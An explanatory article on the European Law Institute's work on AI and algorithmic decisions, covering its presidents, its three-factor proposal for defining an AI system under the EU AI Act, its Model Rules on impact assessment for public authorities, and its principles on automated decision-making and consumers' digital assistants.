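# The European Law Institute's Work on AI and Algorithmic Decisions, and the Presidents Who Led It

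## The Institute, its presidents and how it makes a text

The European Law Institute (ELI), founded in 2011, is an independent Vienna-based association of judges, practising lawyers and legal academics. Its members draft model laws, principles and practical guidance for Europe and comment on European Union bills. Its model was the American Law Institute, a much older body that does similar work in the United States, and the two now work together on principles for the governance of biometrics, according to the American Law Institute's *ELI President Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

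ELI has about 1,800 individual members, as well as institutional members such as courts and professional associations. The University of Vienna hosts the secretariat, and the EU co-funds some of the work. Despite this support, the treasurer forecast a small deficit for 2026, and the president put fundraising first in her strategy, according to the European Law Institute's *Draft Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2026).

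ELI's publications have no binding force of their own. Its model rules are proposals about what the law should be, which a legislature may copy, a court may rely on, or two companies may write into their contract.

### From proposal to vote

ELI's main decision-making body is the Council, an elected assembly of several dozen jurists. A seven-member Executive Committee, which includes the president, handles administration and looks for new projects. Under the *ELI Project Guidelines* (2024), the Committee weighs four criteria: whether a text would make a material difference to people in Europe, whether the topic is so central that those people would expect ELI to have a view, whether the work would add something new and robust, and whether it could become a standard reference. A project should generally meet at least three of them.

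The prospective Reporters, who will do the drafting, then submit a proposal and a feasibility study. The study must outline all of the black-letter rules (the numbered articles, not the comments that explain them) and include a sample. After reviewing these, the Council can adopt the project, ask for more work or reject it.

Several groups read the drafts as they develop. An Advisory Committee of senior experts, who need not belong to ELI, comments throughout. Two or three of its members also sit on the Council and act as Assessors, auditing the quality of the work and writing a separate report at the end. Any individual member can join the project's Members Consultative Committee. The Scientific Director, a senior academic who works under the Executive Committee's authority, meets the Reporters from time to time and guides the drafting. ELI pays for travel and similar expenses but not for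 the Reporters' time, and it accepts outside money only if the funder sets no conditions on the results.

A finished draft goes through three versions. The participants examine the first version at a meeting, provision by provision. The Reporters revise it, and the advisers and the Council comment on the new version. The Council then votes on a final version. In March 2026, for example, it approved a draft on corporate criminal liability by 30 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. The Fellows, the members who vote on ELI's texts, then have at least three weeks to vote, and they can only approve or reject the text.

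Reporters may instead choose an accelerated procedure, which aims at Council approval within a year and needs no vote of the Fellows. However, a separate article of the Guidelines allows ELI to publish a completed project as its official position only after votes by both the Council and the Fellows, with no exception for accelerated projects.

Some ELI texts do not go through this process, because the Guidelines allow quicker reactions to legal developments. The European Law Institute's catalogue, *ELI Instruments*, has separate headings for Innovation Papers and for responses to public consultations. An Innovation Paper is short and more tentative. One member usually writes it, and the Council approves it. A consultation response answers questions that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has put to the public, and must meet the Commission's deadline.

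Full instruments and Innovation Papers are easy to confuse because both can have "principles" in their titles. ELI's 2022 Model Rules on algorithms in public administration are a full instrument, while its Guiding Principles on automated decision-making, from the same year, are an Innovation Paper. Neither has legal force, but a full instrument has normally passed review by many more readers.

### Three presidents

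A president serves a two-year term and may serve two in a row. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of law at the University of Vienna and a founding member, was ELI's third president, from September 2017 to September 2021, according to the European Law Institute's short biography, *Christiane Wendehorst*. The Council elected her successor, Pascal Pichonnaz, on 11 February 2021 to take office that September, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Council Elects Next ELI President, Vice-Presidents and Treasurer* (2021), so accounts that put the end of her presidency in 2022 are wrong.

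Pichonnaz, who teaches contract law and Roman law at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, began a second term in September 2023. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a professor of commercial law at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, succeeded him on 23 September 2025. The European Law Institute's *Draft Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2025) show that he opened that day's meeting in Vienna as president and she closed it as his successor.

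All three have worked on AI for ELI, though often not as president. Wendehorst became Scientific Director after her presidency. In that period she chaired the team that commented on the EU's new Product Liability Directive and co-drafted ELI's proposal on the definition of an AI system. Pichonnaz co-wrote the 2022 response on liability for AI and sat on the advisory committee for the Model Rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell wrote the Guiding Principles three years before she took office. She is also listed in the European Law Institute's *President* as Co-Reporter of the 2025 rules on digital assistants, software that helps consumers make contracts or makes contracts for them.

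A text is therefore not necessarily the work of whoever was president that year. A president chairs the Council, represents ELI to outside bodies and steers the programme, but she does not always get her way. In March 2026 Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell was one of the prospective Reporters for a project on tokenising real estate (representing interests in land as tradable digital tokens). The Council liked the idea but sent the feasibility study back for further work, by 31 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

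### What counts as an AI system

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Wendehorst (2024), in *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU*, describes it as product-safety law of the kind the EU has long applied to machines, medical devices and toys. The maker must meet essential safety requirements, someone must check that the product conforms to them, and public authorities monitor the market. She adds that the Act departs from that pattern by covering risks such as discrimination, surveillance and manipulation as well as physical injury, and by placing duties on professional users of AI, including public authorities.

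The Act's rules are stricter for uses of AI that pose greater risks. It bans a few practices outright, such as predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include some safety components of products that other laws already regulate, and systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as helping a judge research and apply the law. Certain systems, such as those that make deepfakes, must meet transparency requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as large language models. Most AI systems fall into none of these groups and face almost no binding requirements.

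All of this assumes that the software is an "AI system". Article 3(1) defines one as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions that can influence its surroundings. Wendehorst considers almost everything in this definition unclear. Adaptation is optional, autonomy comes in degrees, and ordinary software also turns inputs into outputs that affect the world, so whether software counts as an AI system depends mostly on the word "infers".

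Wendehorst, a former ELI president, and Bernhard Nessler, an AI researcher at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, had proposed a solution in a German law journal in the summer of 2024. The Commission opened a consultation on the definition that November, and on 11 December ELI submitted their "three-factor approach" as its response, with the Council's approval. Pichonnaz, then president, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, a future president, had both commented on the draft, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024).

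The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) gives the factors as follows:

- **Factor I:** how much data or domain-specific knowledge went into developing the system.
- **Factor II:** how far the system creates know-how while it operates. Wendehorst's own article puts this as the degree of goal-directed optimisation or search at the time of use.
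- **Factor III:** how formally indeterminate the outputs are, in other words how much room the task leaves for discretion about the right answer.

Each factor is a matter of degree, and anyone classifying a system has to consider all three together. Groß (2025) gives an example from each end of the scale in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)*, a practising lawyer's summary of the journal article. A large language model rates high on all three factors and is plainly an AI system, while a booking system that runs on fixed business rules has none of them to a relevant degree and is not one. For software in between, Groß uses the factors to structure a case-by-case judgment, and he concedes that legal certainty remains hard to reach.

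A traditional chess program lies in between. It uses minimax, a procedure that looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply, scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. It has learned nothing from data, but the formula contains a good deal of chess knowledge, so knowledge in development is moderate. Know-how created in operation is high because the program works out answers for positions its programmers never considered. Indeterminacy is low because the rules of chess define exactly what a win is. The factors point in different directions, so a lawyer could argue either way, but the weight Wendehorst's wording gives to search probably favours classifying the program as AI.

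The European Commission took the opposite view in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted on 29 July. The guidelines divide the legal definition into seven elements and treat the ability to infer as the indispensable one. They exclude four groups of software: tools that speed up established mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction. They give the minimax chess program as an example of a classical heuristic because it applies predefined rules and does not learn from data.

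That reason is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same guidelines, which counts expert systems and search methods as AI techniques although they too work from knowledge that people have encoded. The chess program is still a hard case under ELI's factors, but they show that the disagreement is about whether search at the time of use should count.

More is at stake with linear and logistic regression, long-established methods for fitting a formula to data, because lenders use logistic regression to score credit applicants. The Commission mentions both as optimisation methods outside the definition and suggests that many years of settled use may indicate mere "basic data processing", but a method's age has little to do with its effect on the people it scores. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic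 regression falls within the definition. Under ELI's factors, a credit score could reasonably count as AI, because its developers derive it from data and because, as Groß notes, no formal standard fixes how to weigh income against payment history.

At ELI's webinar in February 2025, by contrast, Wendehorst and Nessler warned that the Commission's approach could cover too much, including simple software such as spelling and grammar checkers.

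The Commission did not adopt the three factors. Its guidelines distinguish between building a system and using it, much as ELI's first two factors do, but nothing in the documents indicates that the distinction came from ELI. The matter remains open because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (June 2026) reported no earlier detailed technical analysis of the Act's concept of inference.

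### AI in the courts, and in ELI's own drafting

Under Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, ELI has taken up AI in judicial decision-making in a new project. It had touched on the subject in 2024, during Pichonnaz's presidency, when its standards of judicial independence required judges to keep oversight of any process that technology assists. Sir Geoffrey Vos, ELI's First Vice-President and at the time one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, described the project's starting point in *ELI’s Impact on the Courts, the Judiciary and Legal Practice* (2026), a speech he gave in Madrid on 1 June.

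Vos assumes that AI can already advise judges reliably in a range of cases, or soon will be able to, and that courts cannot long resist the economic pressure to use it. He would begin with uses most people could accept, such as transcription, translation, document summaries and legal research, and perhaps low-value disputes or those whose outcome is a matter of calculation. He expects wide agreement that human judges should sit in the highest courts and decide matters such as serious crime and child custody.

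The hard questions concern the cases in between. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and it is uncertain whether a machine can be one. If AI took over decisions at first instance, judges might lose the skills they need to hear appeals. Vos also sees a practical difficulty in the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. A judge can rubber-stamp hundreds of machine recommendations quickly, but checking the reasoning behind each one would use up much of the time saved.

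ELI's principles on the digitalisation of civil justice, from a separate and older project, already contain a partial answer. Principle 15, as Vos reported it, favours AI throughout the civil justice system, subject to accountability and human oversight, but not generally as a replacement for judicial decisions. The parties may nevertheless agree to an automated decision if their consent is free, express and fully informed. Vos expects the first machine-made judgments to come from such agreements, because litigants will not want to wait, sometimes for years, for a judge. But consent is less free when the alternative is a delay of years, which weakens the safeguard.

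Since its March meeting, the Council has adopted the project on judicial decision-making, which allows drafting to go ahead, and approved the civil justice principles, according to the European Law Institute's *Council Decisions 2026* (2026). Vos had expected ELI to publish the principles in the summer, but its catalogue of instruments, which already contains other titles from 2026, does not list them.

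ELI has also begun to regulate its own use of AI. In March 2026 Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell told the Council about a draft Policy on the Use of AI Tools in Drafting ELI Instruments and a committee that would finalise it and provide oversight. The issue is delicate because ELI's authority rests on collaborative drafting by jurists from different countries and professions. None of the twelve Council decisions listed for 2026 concerns the policy, which suggests it is still a draft.

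## Impact assessments for algorithms used by public authorities

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) would require a public authority to study the likely effects of certain algorithms before using them. Such impact assessments have long been standard in environmental law, where the developer of a motorway must describe the likely damage before building starts. The Model Rules adapt that procedure to software, with additions from data protection law and a Canadian government directive on automated decisions.

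The project team first met on 15 April 2020, during Wendehorst's presidency. The Council approved the draft on 22 January 2022, under Pichonnaz, according to the European Law Institute's *Council Decision CD 2022/2* (2022). The Reporters were Marc Clément, a French administrative court judge, and two law professors, Paul Craig from the United Kingdom and Jens-Peter Schneider from Germany. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell sat on the project's Members Consultative Committee.

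In 2021, while the team was working, the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. Its tax authorities had used a fraud-detection algorithm that was more likely to flag people with a second nationality, and thousands of families ended up in debt, some for money they did not owe.

### Why the rules cover more than AI

The Model Rules apply to any "algorithmic decision-making system", meaning a computational process, with or without AI, that makes a decision for a public authority or supports an official who makes one. The definition covers support because a program that only prepares the file or proposes an answer can still strongly influence the official.

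They gave two reasons for not limiting the rules to AI. Lawyers can often dispute whether a given system is AI, and conventional software can also do harm. The later argument over the word "infers" in the AI Act supports the first reason. The fiasco over British school exam results in 2020 supports the second. Fairly simple algorithms caused it, according to *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making* (Gontarz, 2023), an article by a doctoral researcher in administrative law at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poland.

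"Decision" is just as broad a term, and includes warnings, advice, secret surveillance and changes of policy, such as putting cameras in a district where software has detected more crime. The rules apply to courts only when they act as administrators. The drafters also favoured assessments for judicial software, but thought a supervisor with power over judges would threaten judicial independence.

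A definition this wide also covers spell-checkers and antivirus programs, so the rules need a way to sort out the systems that matter.

### Listing and screening

A ministry that buys software to decide who is eligible for housing benefit, and instructs local offices to use it, is the "implementing authority". It is responsible for the assessment but may delegate the work.

A country that adopted the Model Rules would draw up two lists. Annex 1 would name systems that always need an assessment and mark some of them as always high risk. Annex 2 would name exempt systems, such as common chatbots and some national security tools. ELI left both annexes empty for legislatures to fill, but in its comments it suggests candidates for Annex 1, including facial recognition and systems that determine eligibility for social security. The ministry's software would therefore probably be in Annex 1.

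If the software were on neither list, the ministry would have to screen it under Article 4. It would answer a mostly multiple-choice questionnaire in which each answer carries points, and the total would put the software in one of three risk classes. Low-risk software would need no assessment, substantial-risk software would need a standard assessment, and high-risk software would need a standard assessment plus an expert audit and a public consultation. The ministry would publish its answers within two weeks, even if the result was low risk.

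ELI wrote only sample questions. With its sample values, the housing-benefit software might score as follows:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is a trade secret | +1 |
| The impact of a decision is difficult to reverse | +2 |
| The ministry consulted affected communities about its definition of fairness | −1 |
| Another authority has already assessed the same system | −10 |
| **Total** | **−8** |

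This total shows how the method works, but it cannot classify the software because the drafters set no thresholds between the classes. They also meant the reduction for an earlier assessment to depend on the maximum score of the full questionnaire, which would have many more questions. Ten points outweigh the other answers here partly because there are only three of them.

The drafters explained that they lacked the technical expertise and political legitimacy to fix the weights, and elsewhere that they lacked practical experience with such systems in the public sector. Their lack of experience is the better explanation. The political argument has some force, because whether a risk of discrimination should count for twice or five times as much as a secret algorithm depends on values as well as facts, and an association of jurists has no mandate to settle it. But the drafters also proposed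 intervals for reviewing systems, which they described as suggestions that practice might change, and they could have offered default weights on the same terms. A legislature that copies the rules must still set the weights, which is the hardest part of the screening.

The large score reduction for earlier assessments is also questionable. ELI justifies it by saying that a system becomes less risky once it is widely used. Yet ELI warns in its comments on the assessment report that a failure does more damage when a few central systems replace many separate decision-makers. A flaw that the first authority missed could spread to other authorities, each of which would have a lower score because of the earlier assessment.

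### What the ministry has to write

Before starting the report, the ministry may carry out "scoping" under Article 5 to identify the issues that need the most attention. It can consult experts and the public, or ask the supervisory authority to do the scoping. If the authority does it, the ministry must take "utmost account" of the result and give reasons for any departure from it. Scoping cannot remove a subject from the report.

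Article 6 lists what the report must contain. The ministry describes how the software works, how its developers chose the training data and which other systems it exchanges data with. It assesses how well the software serves the purpose of the benefit. It considers the effects on individual rights, democracy, society and the environment, and on its own staff, who may trust the software too much or too little. It also describes its safeguards, including human control, data security, explanations for applicants and redress for those harmed.

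One subject of the assessment is accuracy across groups, and the accompanying questionnaire defines three measures for it. Accuracy is the share of all cases the system gets right, precision is the share of its positive results that are correct, and sensitivity is the share of actual positive cases that it finds. In a hypothetical example, 800 of 1,000 applicants are entitled to a benefit. The software approves 740 of them and wrongly approves 20 of the other 200. Its accuracy is 92%, its precision about 97% and its sensitivity 92.5%, so 60 entitled people go without the benefit. If 100 of the entitled applicants are disabled and the software refuses 30 of them, sensitivity is 70% for disabled applicants and about 96% for everyone else, a difference that the overall figures don't show.

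The report ends with the level of risk (unless Annex 1 has already settled it), a judgment on whether the software is necessary and proportionate, including any reasonable alternatives, and a reasoned statement that its use is legal. The drafters put legality last so that officials would consider all the effects with an open mind before doing a narrower compliance check. They asked about benefits as well as risks, partly because some authorities adopt software without checking that it works. The ministry can reuse assessments it has made under other laws, such as data protection law.

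The supplier holds much of this information. Article 7 therefore requires the supplier to give the ministry everything it needs for the report and to set up a joint project team with it. The ministry's own staff must run the final tests on equipment the ministry uses. The rules might not bind a private company directly, so the ministry has to write these duties into the purchase contract.

Article 8 protects personal data, trade secrets and security information. The supplier may ask for other information to stay confidential, but it must justify the request, and the ministry must weigh it against the need for transparency. The report must explain how people can access the source code and the training and testing data. The ministry can restrict or refuse that access where legitimate interests require it.

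### Extra steps for high-risk systems

Under Article 10, an independent board of experts must audit the report on a high-risk system. The supervisory authority appoints the board through an open competition, and nobody with links to the ministry or its suppliers can be a member. The experts can inspect the source code and the data and try out the software, but their main task is to check the report. To save time, the drafters did not require a full audit of the software.

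The ministry then publishes its report and the audit, leaving out any secret information, and consults the public for at least 30 days. It must give a chance to take part to people the system specifically affects, such as tenants on low incomes in the case of housing benefit. A public hearing is optional. Finally, the ministry writes an extended report under Article 12, responding to the experts and the public and giving a reasoned opinion on whether to go ahead.

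These steps apply only if Annex 1 lists the software as always high risk or the ministry concludes in its own report that the risk is high. This is a weakness, because an authority that wants to avoid an audit has a reason to conclude that the risk is not high. The supervisor can investigate whether the assessment was done properly, but nobody outside the ministry has to confirm the classification in advance.

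The rules also have an exception for emergencies. An authority may use a system first and assess it immediately afterwards if it is responding to an imminent public emergency, if delay would significantly harm the system's purpose, and if the risk of going ahead does not outweigh the risk of waiting. The drafters had in mind contact tracing and vaccination appointments during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they ruled out general threats of crime or terrorism.

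### Why the assessment is not a licence

The ministry must publish the final assessment report online for as long as it uses the software and for at least a year afterwards. The supervisor receives an unedited copy and keeps a public register of reports, screening results and open consultations. The ministry must review the software after six months of use, unless it has done so in the previous three months, and then every two years. It must also do so whenever there are signs of serious harm not anticipated in the report. The experts can comment on an amended report, but the ministry does not have to consult the public again.

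Under the European Law Institute's Model Rules, a public authority breaks the law if it skips a required assessment. After a proper assessment, it decides for itself whether to use the software, even if the report is damning. The Model Rules create a procedure but set no new standards for the software. If full transparency is too expensive, for example, the authority can say so in the report and explain why.

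Under Article 15, if an assessment is missing or inadequate, the supervisor first recommends that the ministry stop using the software. If the ministry refuses, the supervisor can go to court or, where the constitution permits, issue a binding order. If the ministry has properly assessed the software, the supervisor can advise against using it but cannot challenge the decision to use it, whatever the assessment found.

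Members of the public can complain to the supervisor under Article 16 that an assessment is missing or inadequate. They need a sufficient interest in the matter or, in some countries, an infringed right. Non-governmental organisations that meet legal requirements automatically qualify. The supervisor normally has three months to decide. A court can then review a rejected complaint, a failure to decide, or the ministry's continued use of software after a recommendation to stop. An applicant refused housing benefit can also ask a court to review the refusal on the ground that nobody properly assessed the software behind it.

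### Can a court review a whole system?

Gontarz starts by pointing out that when ordinary court review corrects one decision, it leaves the faulty system in place. His example is a Polish system from 2014 that used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. People in the third profile were offered nothing attractive, and in some cases being a single mother or having a disability was enough to put someone there. Officials kept the questions secret until Panoptykon, a campaign group, obtained them through a freedom of information request. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled the regulation on collecting the data unconstitutional.

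English courts can examine the rules of a whole administrative scheme, which lawyers there call systemic review. Polish administrative courts can review only the kinds of act on a closed list, which leaves out general policies and most regulations. They can annul a decision that rests on wrong data, but they cannot strike down the system that produced it. Gontarz thinks changing this would require a constitutional amendment. Evidence is another obstacle, because these courts work from documents and are poorly placed to hear experts on software.

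He largely endorses the Model Rules as a way around both problems. Under them, experts examine the software before anyone uses it, and courts review the supervisor's decision, which is the kind of act they already handle. He still asks who should supervise, what the annexes should contain, and whether courts can review the supervisor's technical judgments without having to change.

ELI addresses some of these points in its comments. Data protection authorities could act as supervisors if they had the necessary staff and expertise. Complaints go to a specialised body first because the field is technical. The provisions on courts are general so that each country can fit them to its own procedure. Legislatures can also offer stronger protection.

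But the Model Rules fill less of the gap than Gontarz suggests. The supervisor decides only whether an assessment was properly done, so a court reviewing the supervisor's decision can consider only that question. If Polish officials had assessed the profiling system thoroughly and reported its effect on single mothers, a complaint under Article 16 would have failed. Opponents would have gained a public document to use in a discrimination case or a political campaign, but they would still have needed another court or another law to end the practice.

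### The AI Act's own assessment

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which ELI's team worked from, did not require users of AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 of the final Act requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The duty covers high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those for critical infrastructure.

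Software that decides on housing benefit is a listed use under the AI Act only if it is an AI system. A program that merely applies fixed income limits probably is not one, so the ministry could use it without this assessment. Under ELI's rules, the program would at least need screening. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU kept the disputed definition of an AI system when it amended the Act in July 2026.

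The required content is narrower as well. The ministry would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. It would not have to discuss alternatives or effects on democracy.

The ministry would send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority does not have to approve them, and the Act requires neither an independent audit of the assessment nor a public consultation. The full assessment can stay unpublished, but public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The part of the database covering uses such as policing and migration is closed to the public.

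The Act is stricter than ELI's rules in one important respect. High-risk systems must meet binding requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, whereas ELI only asks the ministry to report on them. The two sets of rules could apply together, and ELI intended its rules to supplement the Act.

For now, neither assessment is compulsory. The duty in *Article 27* was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Until December 2027, the main safeguard of this kind is the impact assessment that data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data.

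Systems already on the market before the new date get a further grace period until their design changes significantly. The 2024 version of the Act nevertheless required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. ELI's rules have a similar gap because they let legislatures decide whether systems already in use need an assessment.

The 2026 regulation also makes the assessment easier to complete. The ministry can refer to or copy parts of its data protection assessment, much as ELI's Article 3 would allow, and the Commission's AI Office must provide a template, including through an automated tool. However, a template that officials can fill in automatically may encourage them to treat the assessment as a formality.

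### Uptake

The clearest sign of official interest came from Poland, where the Office of the Prime Minister initiated a translation of the Model Rules, according to the European Law Institute's *AI and Public Administration* (2022). The translation did not amount to adoption, and a year later Gontarz still described the choice of a supervisor and the content of the annexes as decisions the state would have to make. ELI's project page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration*, names no other translation under its heading for events, translations and citations, and it mentions no statute or judgment that draws on the rules.

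The assessment in the final AI Act is weak evidence of ELI's influence, because others had already proposed the idea. As Gontarz points out, the European Parliament had called for algorithmic impact assessments in 2019, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published a tool for public authorities in June 2021. The EU also left out the most demanding parts of ELI's procedure, the expert audit and the public consultation.

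## Principles for automated decisions and for contracts made by digital assistants

Private firms also use software to make decisions, such as when banks refuse loans, platforms close accounts and employers choose whom to interview. In *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2022), a future ELI president, proposed twelve principles for all such uses, because EU rules on automation were spread across laws and bills that covered different systems and used different terms. The ELI Council adopted the text, and ELI published it as an Innovation Paper in May 2022, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Innovation Paper on Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU*.

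Most of the duties fall on the "operator", the person or firm that uses automated decision-making in a business or profession, benefits from it and controls its risks. Public authorities can be operators too, but stricter rules for the public sector take precedence. As in the Model Rules, the software does not have to use AI.

### The twelve principles

| Purpose | No. | Principle in plain words |
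|---|---|---|
| Legality and equal treatment | 1 | An automated decision must obey the law that governs its non-automated equivalent. |
| | 2 | As a general rule, nobody may deny a decision legal effect merely because it is automated. |
| Attribution | 3 | The decision counts as the operator's own. |
| Disclosure and explanation | 4 | People must learn that a decision is automated, unless that is obvious or unnecessary, or the law makes an exception. |
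| | 5 | It must be possible to trace how the system reached any given decision. |
| | 6 | Complexity or opacity does not excuse a decision without reasons. |
| Human involvement | 8 | Automation must not stop people from exercising their rights or going to court, and they should have a human alternative. |
| | 9 | The operator must supervise the system in proportion to the risks. |
| | 10 | The operator must offer human review of certain significant decisions. |
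| Allocation of risk | 7 | The operator bears the risk that the system causes harm. |
| Application of the whole set | 11 | Operators should consider the effects on society and use automation responsibly. |
| | 12 | The greater the risk, the more the other principles demand. |

The duties to disclose, trace and explain differ in scope. A bank whose app screens loan applications must tell applicants that the process is automated, but a shop with a complaints robot at its entrance need not, because the automation is obvious. Operators must be able to trace how any particular decision was reached, for instance when taxpayers allege that a fraud-detection program singles out foreigners, but they need not trace every decision. They must give reasons only for decisions that significantly affect someone, such as a dismissal. For a ranking or a recommendation, publishing the criteria is enough.

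Supervision under Principle 9 covers the system as a whole, because checking every decision would defeat the purpose of automating. A recruitment program that learns from a firm's current staff needs regular checks for bias, whereas one that allocates classrooms needs very few. Principle 10 adds a review of individual cases on request. In Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's example, a ride platform automatically disables the account of any driver who completes fewer than five rides in a week. A driver who missed the target because of a broken phone could ask a person to reconsider.

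But her comments weaken this right. The operator tells people which decisions qualify and on what conditions, and she treats review as voluntary where no law requires it. A platform could exclude dismissals from review and still claim to follow the principle.

Principle 11 goes beyond legal compliance. Her example is a delivery platform that cuts drivers' pay by 30% unless they beat the previous week's average delivery time by at least 2%. Drivers rush to keep their pay, and accidents rise sharply. A responsible operator would have considered that risk before adopting the formula, whether or not a specific law prohibited it.

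### Equivalence, and where it strains

Principle 1 can limit automation or permit it. Software that enforces court orders could find a debtor's bank accounts and seize the money within moments, but the debtor may have a legal right to challenge the order or keep part of the money. If the software cannot assess such exceptions, it must wait until the time for a challenge has passed. The EU's crowdfunding regulation mentions automatic investing only in passing, but under Principle 1 a platform may still offer it if the software follows the ordinary rules on managing a portfolio of loans.

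Principle 2 comes from international trade law. Since 1996, UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, has based its electronic commerce texts on the idea that a message or signature should not lose legal effect just because it is electronic. A 2005 UN convention extended this to contracts that automated systems make without human review. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell applies it to decisions in general, so a shortlist of bidders drawn up by software has the same legal effect as one drawn up by an official. Either can still be unlawful for other reasons, such as bias.

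Equal treatment does not prevent legislators from placing extra duties on automated decisions. She accepts such duties but says a breach should not invalidate the decision unless the law provides for it. Her Principle 6 may be stricter on software than the law is on people, since a private firm can often turn away a customer without explanation.

The idea of equivalence is hardest to apply when nobody foresaw the outcome. Suppose a hotel's pricing software has learned from past bookings to cut prices on quiet nights, and one night it offers a €200 room for €2. A guest books it. Under Principle 3 the offer is the hotel's own, however autonomous the software. The hotel may still escape the contract by proving an excusable mistake, for example that a system failure, bad data or outside interference caused the error even though the hotel took due care. But if the software learned a bad strategy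 from accurate data, the hotel may be unable to prove any of these causes.

A court would then look to the law on the non-automated equivalent, but more than one comparison is possible. If the software is like a clerk who typed the wrong price, many legal systems might release the hotel from the contract, especially if the guest must have noticed the error. If it is like a manager who misjudged the market, the hotel is bound. The law of mistake often depends on what a person believed, and nobody at the hotel had any belief about this price. The Guiding Principles provide no way to choose between the two comparisons, and ELI's later work on contracts returns to this problem repeatedly.

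### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, starts from the opposite presumption. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

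Principle 2 of the Guiding Principles treats an automated decision as valid unless there is a reason not to. This is a general rule that allows exceptions, including for decisions that seriously affect fundamental rights.

The Guiding Principles apply more widely than Article 22, which protects individuals and concerns decisions made without real human involvement. They also cover companies, rankings and software that only assists a human decision-maker. If a bank's software rejects a small company's loan application, Article 22 does not protect the company, but under the principles the company could expect disclosure and reasons. Disclosure would also cover an automated credit score used in the decision.

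The GDPR gives stronger protection to an individual facing a fully automated refusal. It is binding, and where its safeguards apply, the organisation must offer human intervention. It also requires organisations to give meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, whereas Principle 4 covers only the fact that a decision is automated and leaves explanation to other rules.

### Is consumer law ready for digital assistants?

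Neither text settles what happens when consumers use software to act for them. An operator under the Guiding Principles must be acting in a business or profession, so a consumer who uses an app to shop for her is not an operator. ELI addressed consumers' use of such software in a separate project that began in March 2022, whose Reporters included Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Christian Twigg-Flesner, a law professor at Warwick.

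The European Law Institute's interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), covers digital assistants that can conclude contracts as well as search for offers. An assistant may be an app, a feature of a shopping platform, or part of a product, such as a coffee machine that orders its own pods. Using one involves two contracts, one under which the consumer gets the assistant from a supplier and another under which the assistant buys something from a trader.

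The Reporters proposed eight principles for adapting EU law:

1. What the assistant does counts as the consumer's own act.
2. Consumer law applies to the resulting contracts.
3. Traders must still give consumers the usual information before a contract.
4. Traders may not exclude or obstruct assistants without justification.
5. Consumers and traders should both disclose that they are using an assistant.
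6. The ban on manipulating consumers should extend to manipulating their assistants.
7. Consumers must be able to set and change the assistant's parameters, and suppliers must disclose any they have set in advance.
8. Suppliers must disclose conflicts of interest, for example when a platform's assistant might favour certain sellers.

The first principle is harsh on its own, because it binds consumers to contracts they may never have seen. The Reporters justified it by requiring that consumers keep ultimate control. A consumer must be able to stop a contract before it becomes binding, set the parameters, and suspend or disconnect the assistant. The Reporters preferred letting consumers object beforehand over adding a new grace period afterwards, since consumers can already withdraw from many online purchases.

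They then tested several directives, including those on unfair terms, e-commerce, consumer rights, sales and digital content, and found them all "almost 'ADM ready'". Most of the changes they recommended were small. Twigg-Flesner (2023) had presented draft wording for some of them a few weeks earlier in *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*. Consumers would gain a right to use digital assistants, and traders could not design websites that prevent their use. A contract term that forces a consumer to use an assistant would join the list of terms that may be unfair.

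The Reporters used "ready" to mean only that the directives could be applied to assistants without lowering consumer protection. They left questions of mistake and contract validity to national law. They assumed that a consumer whose assistant did something nobody anticipated would remain bound to the trader and could seek redress from the assistant's supplier if the assistant was faulty. They conceded that redress might be difficult in practice and that national law might sometimes invalidate the purchase.

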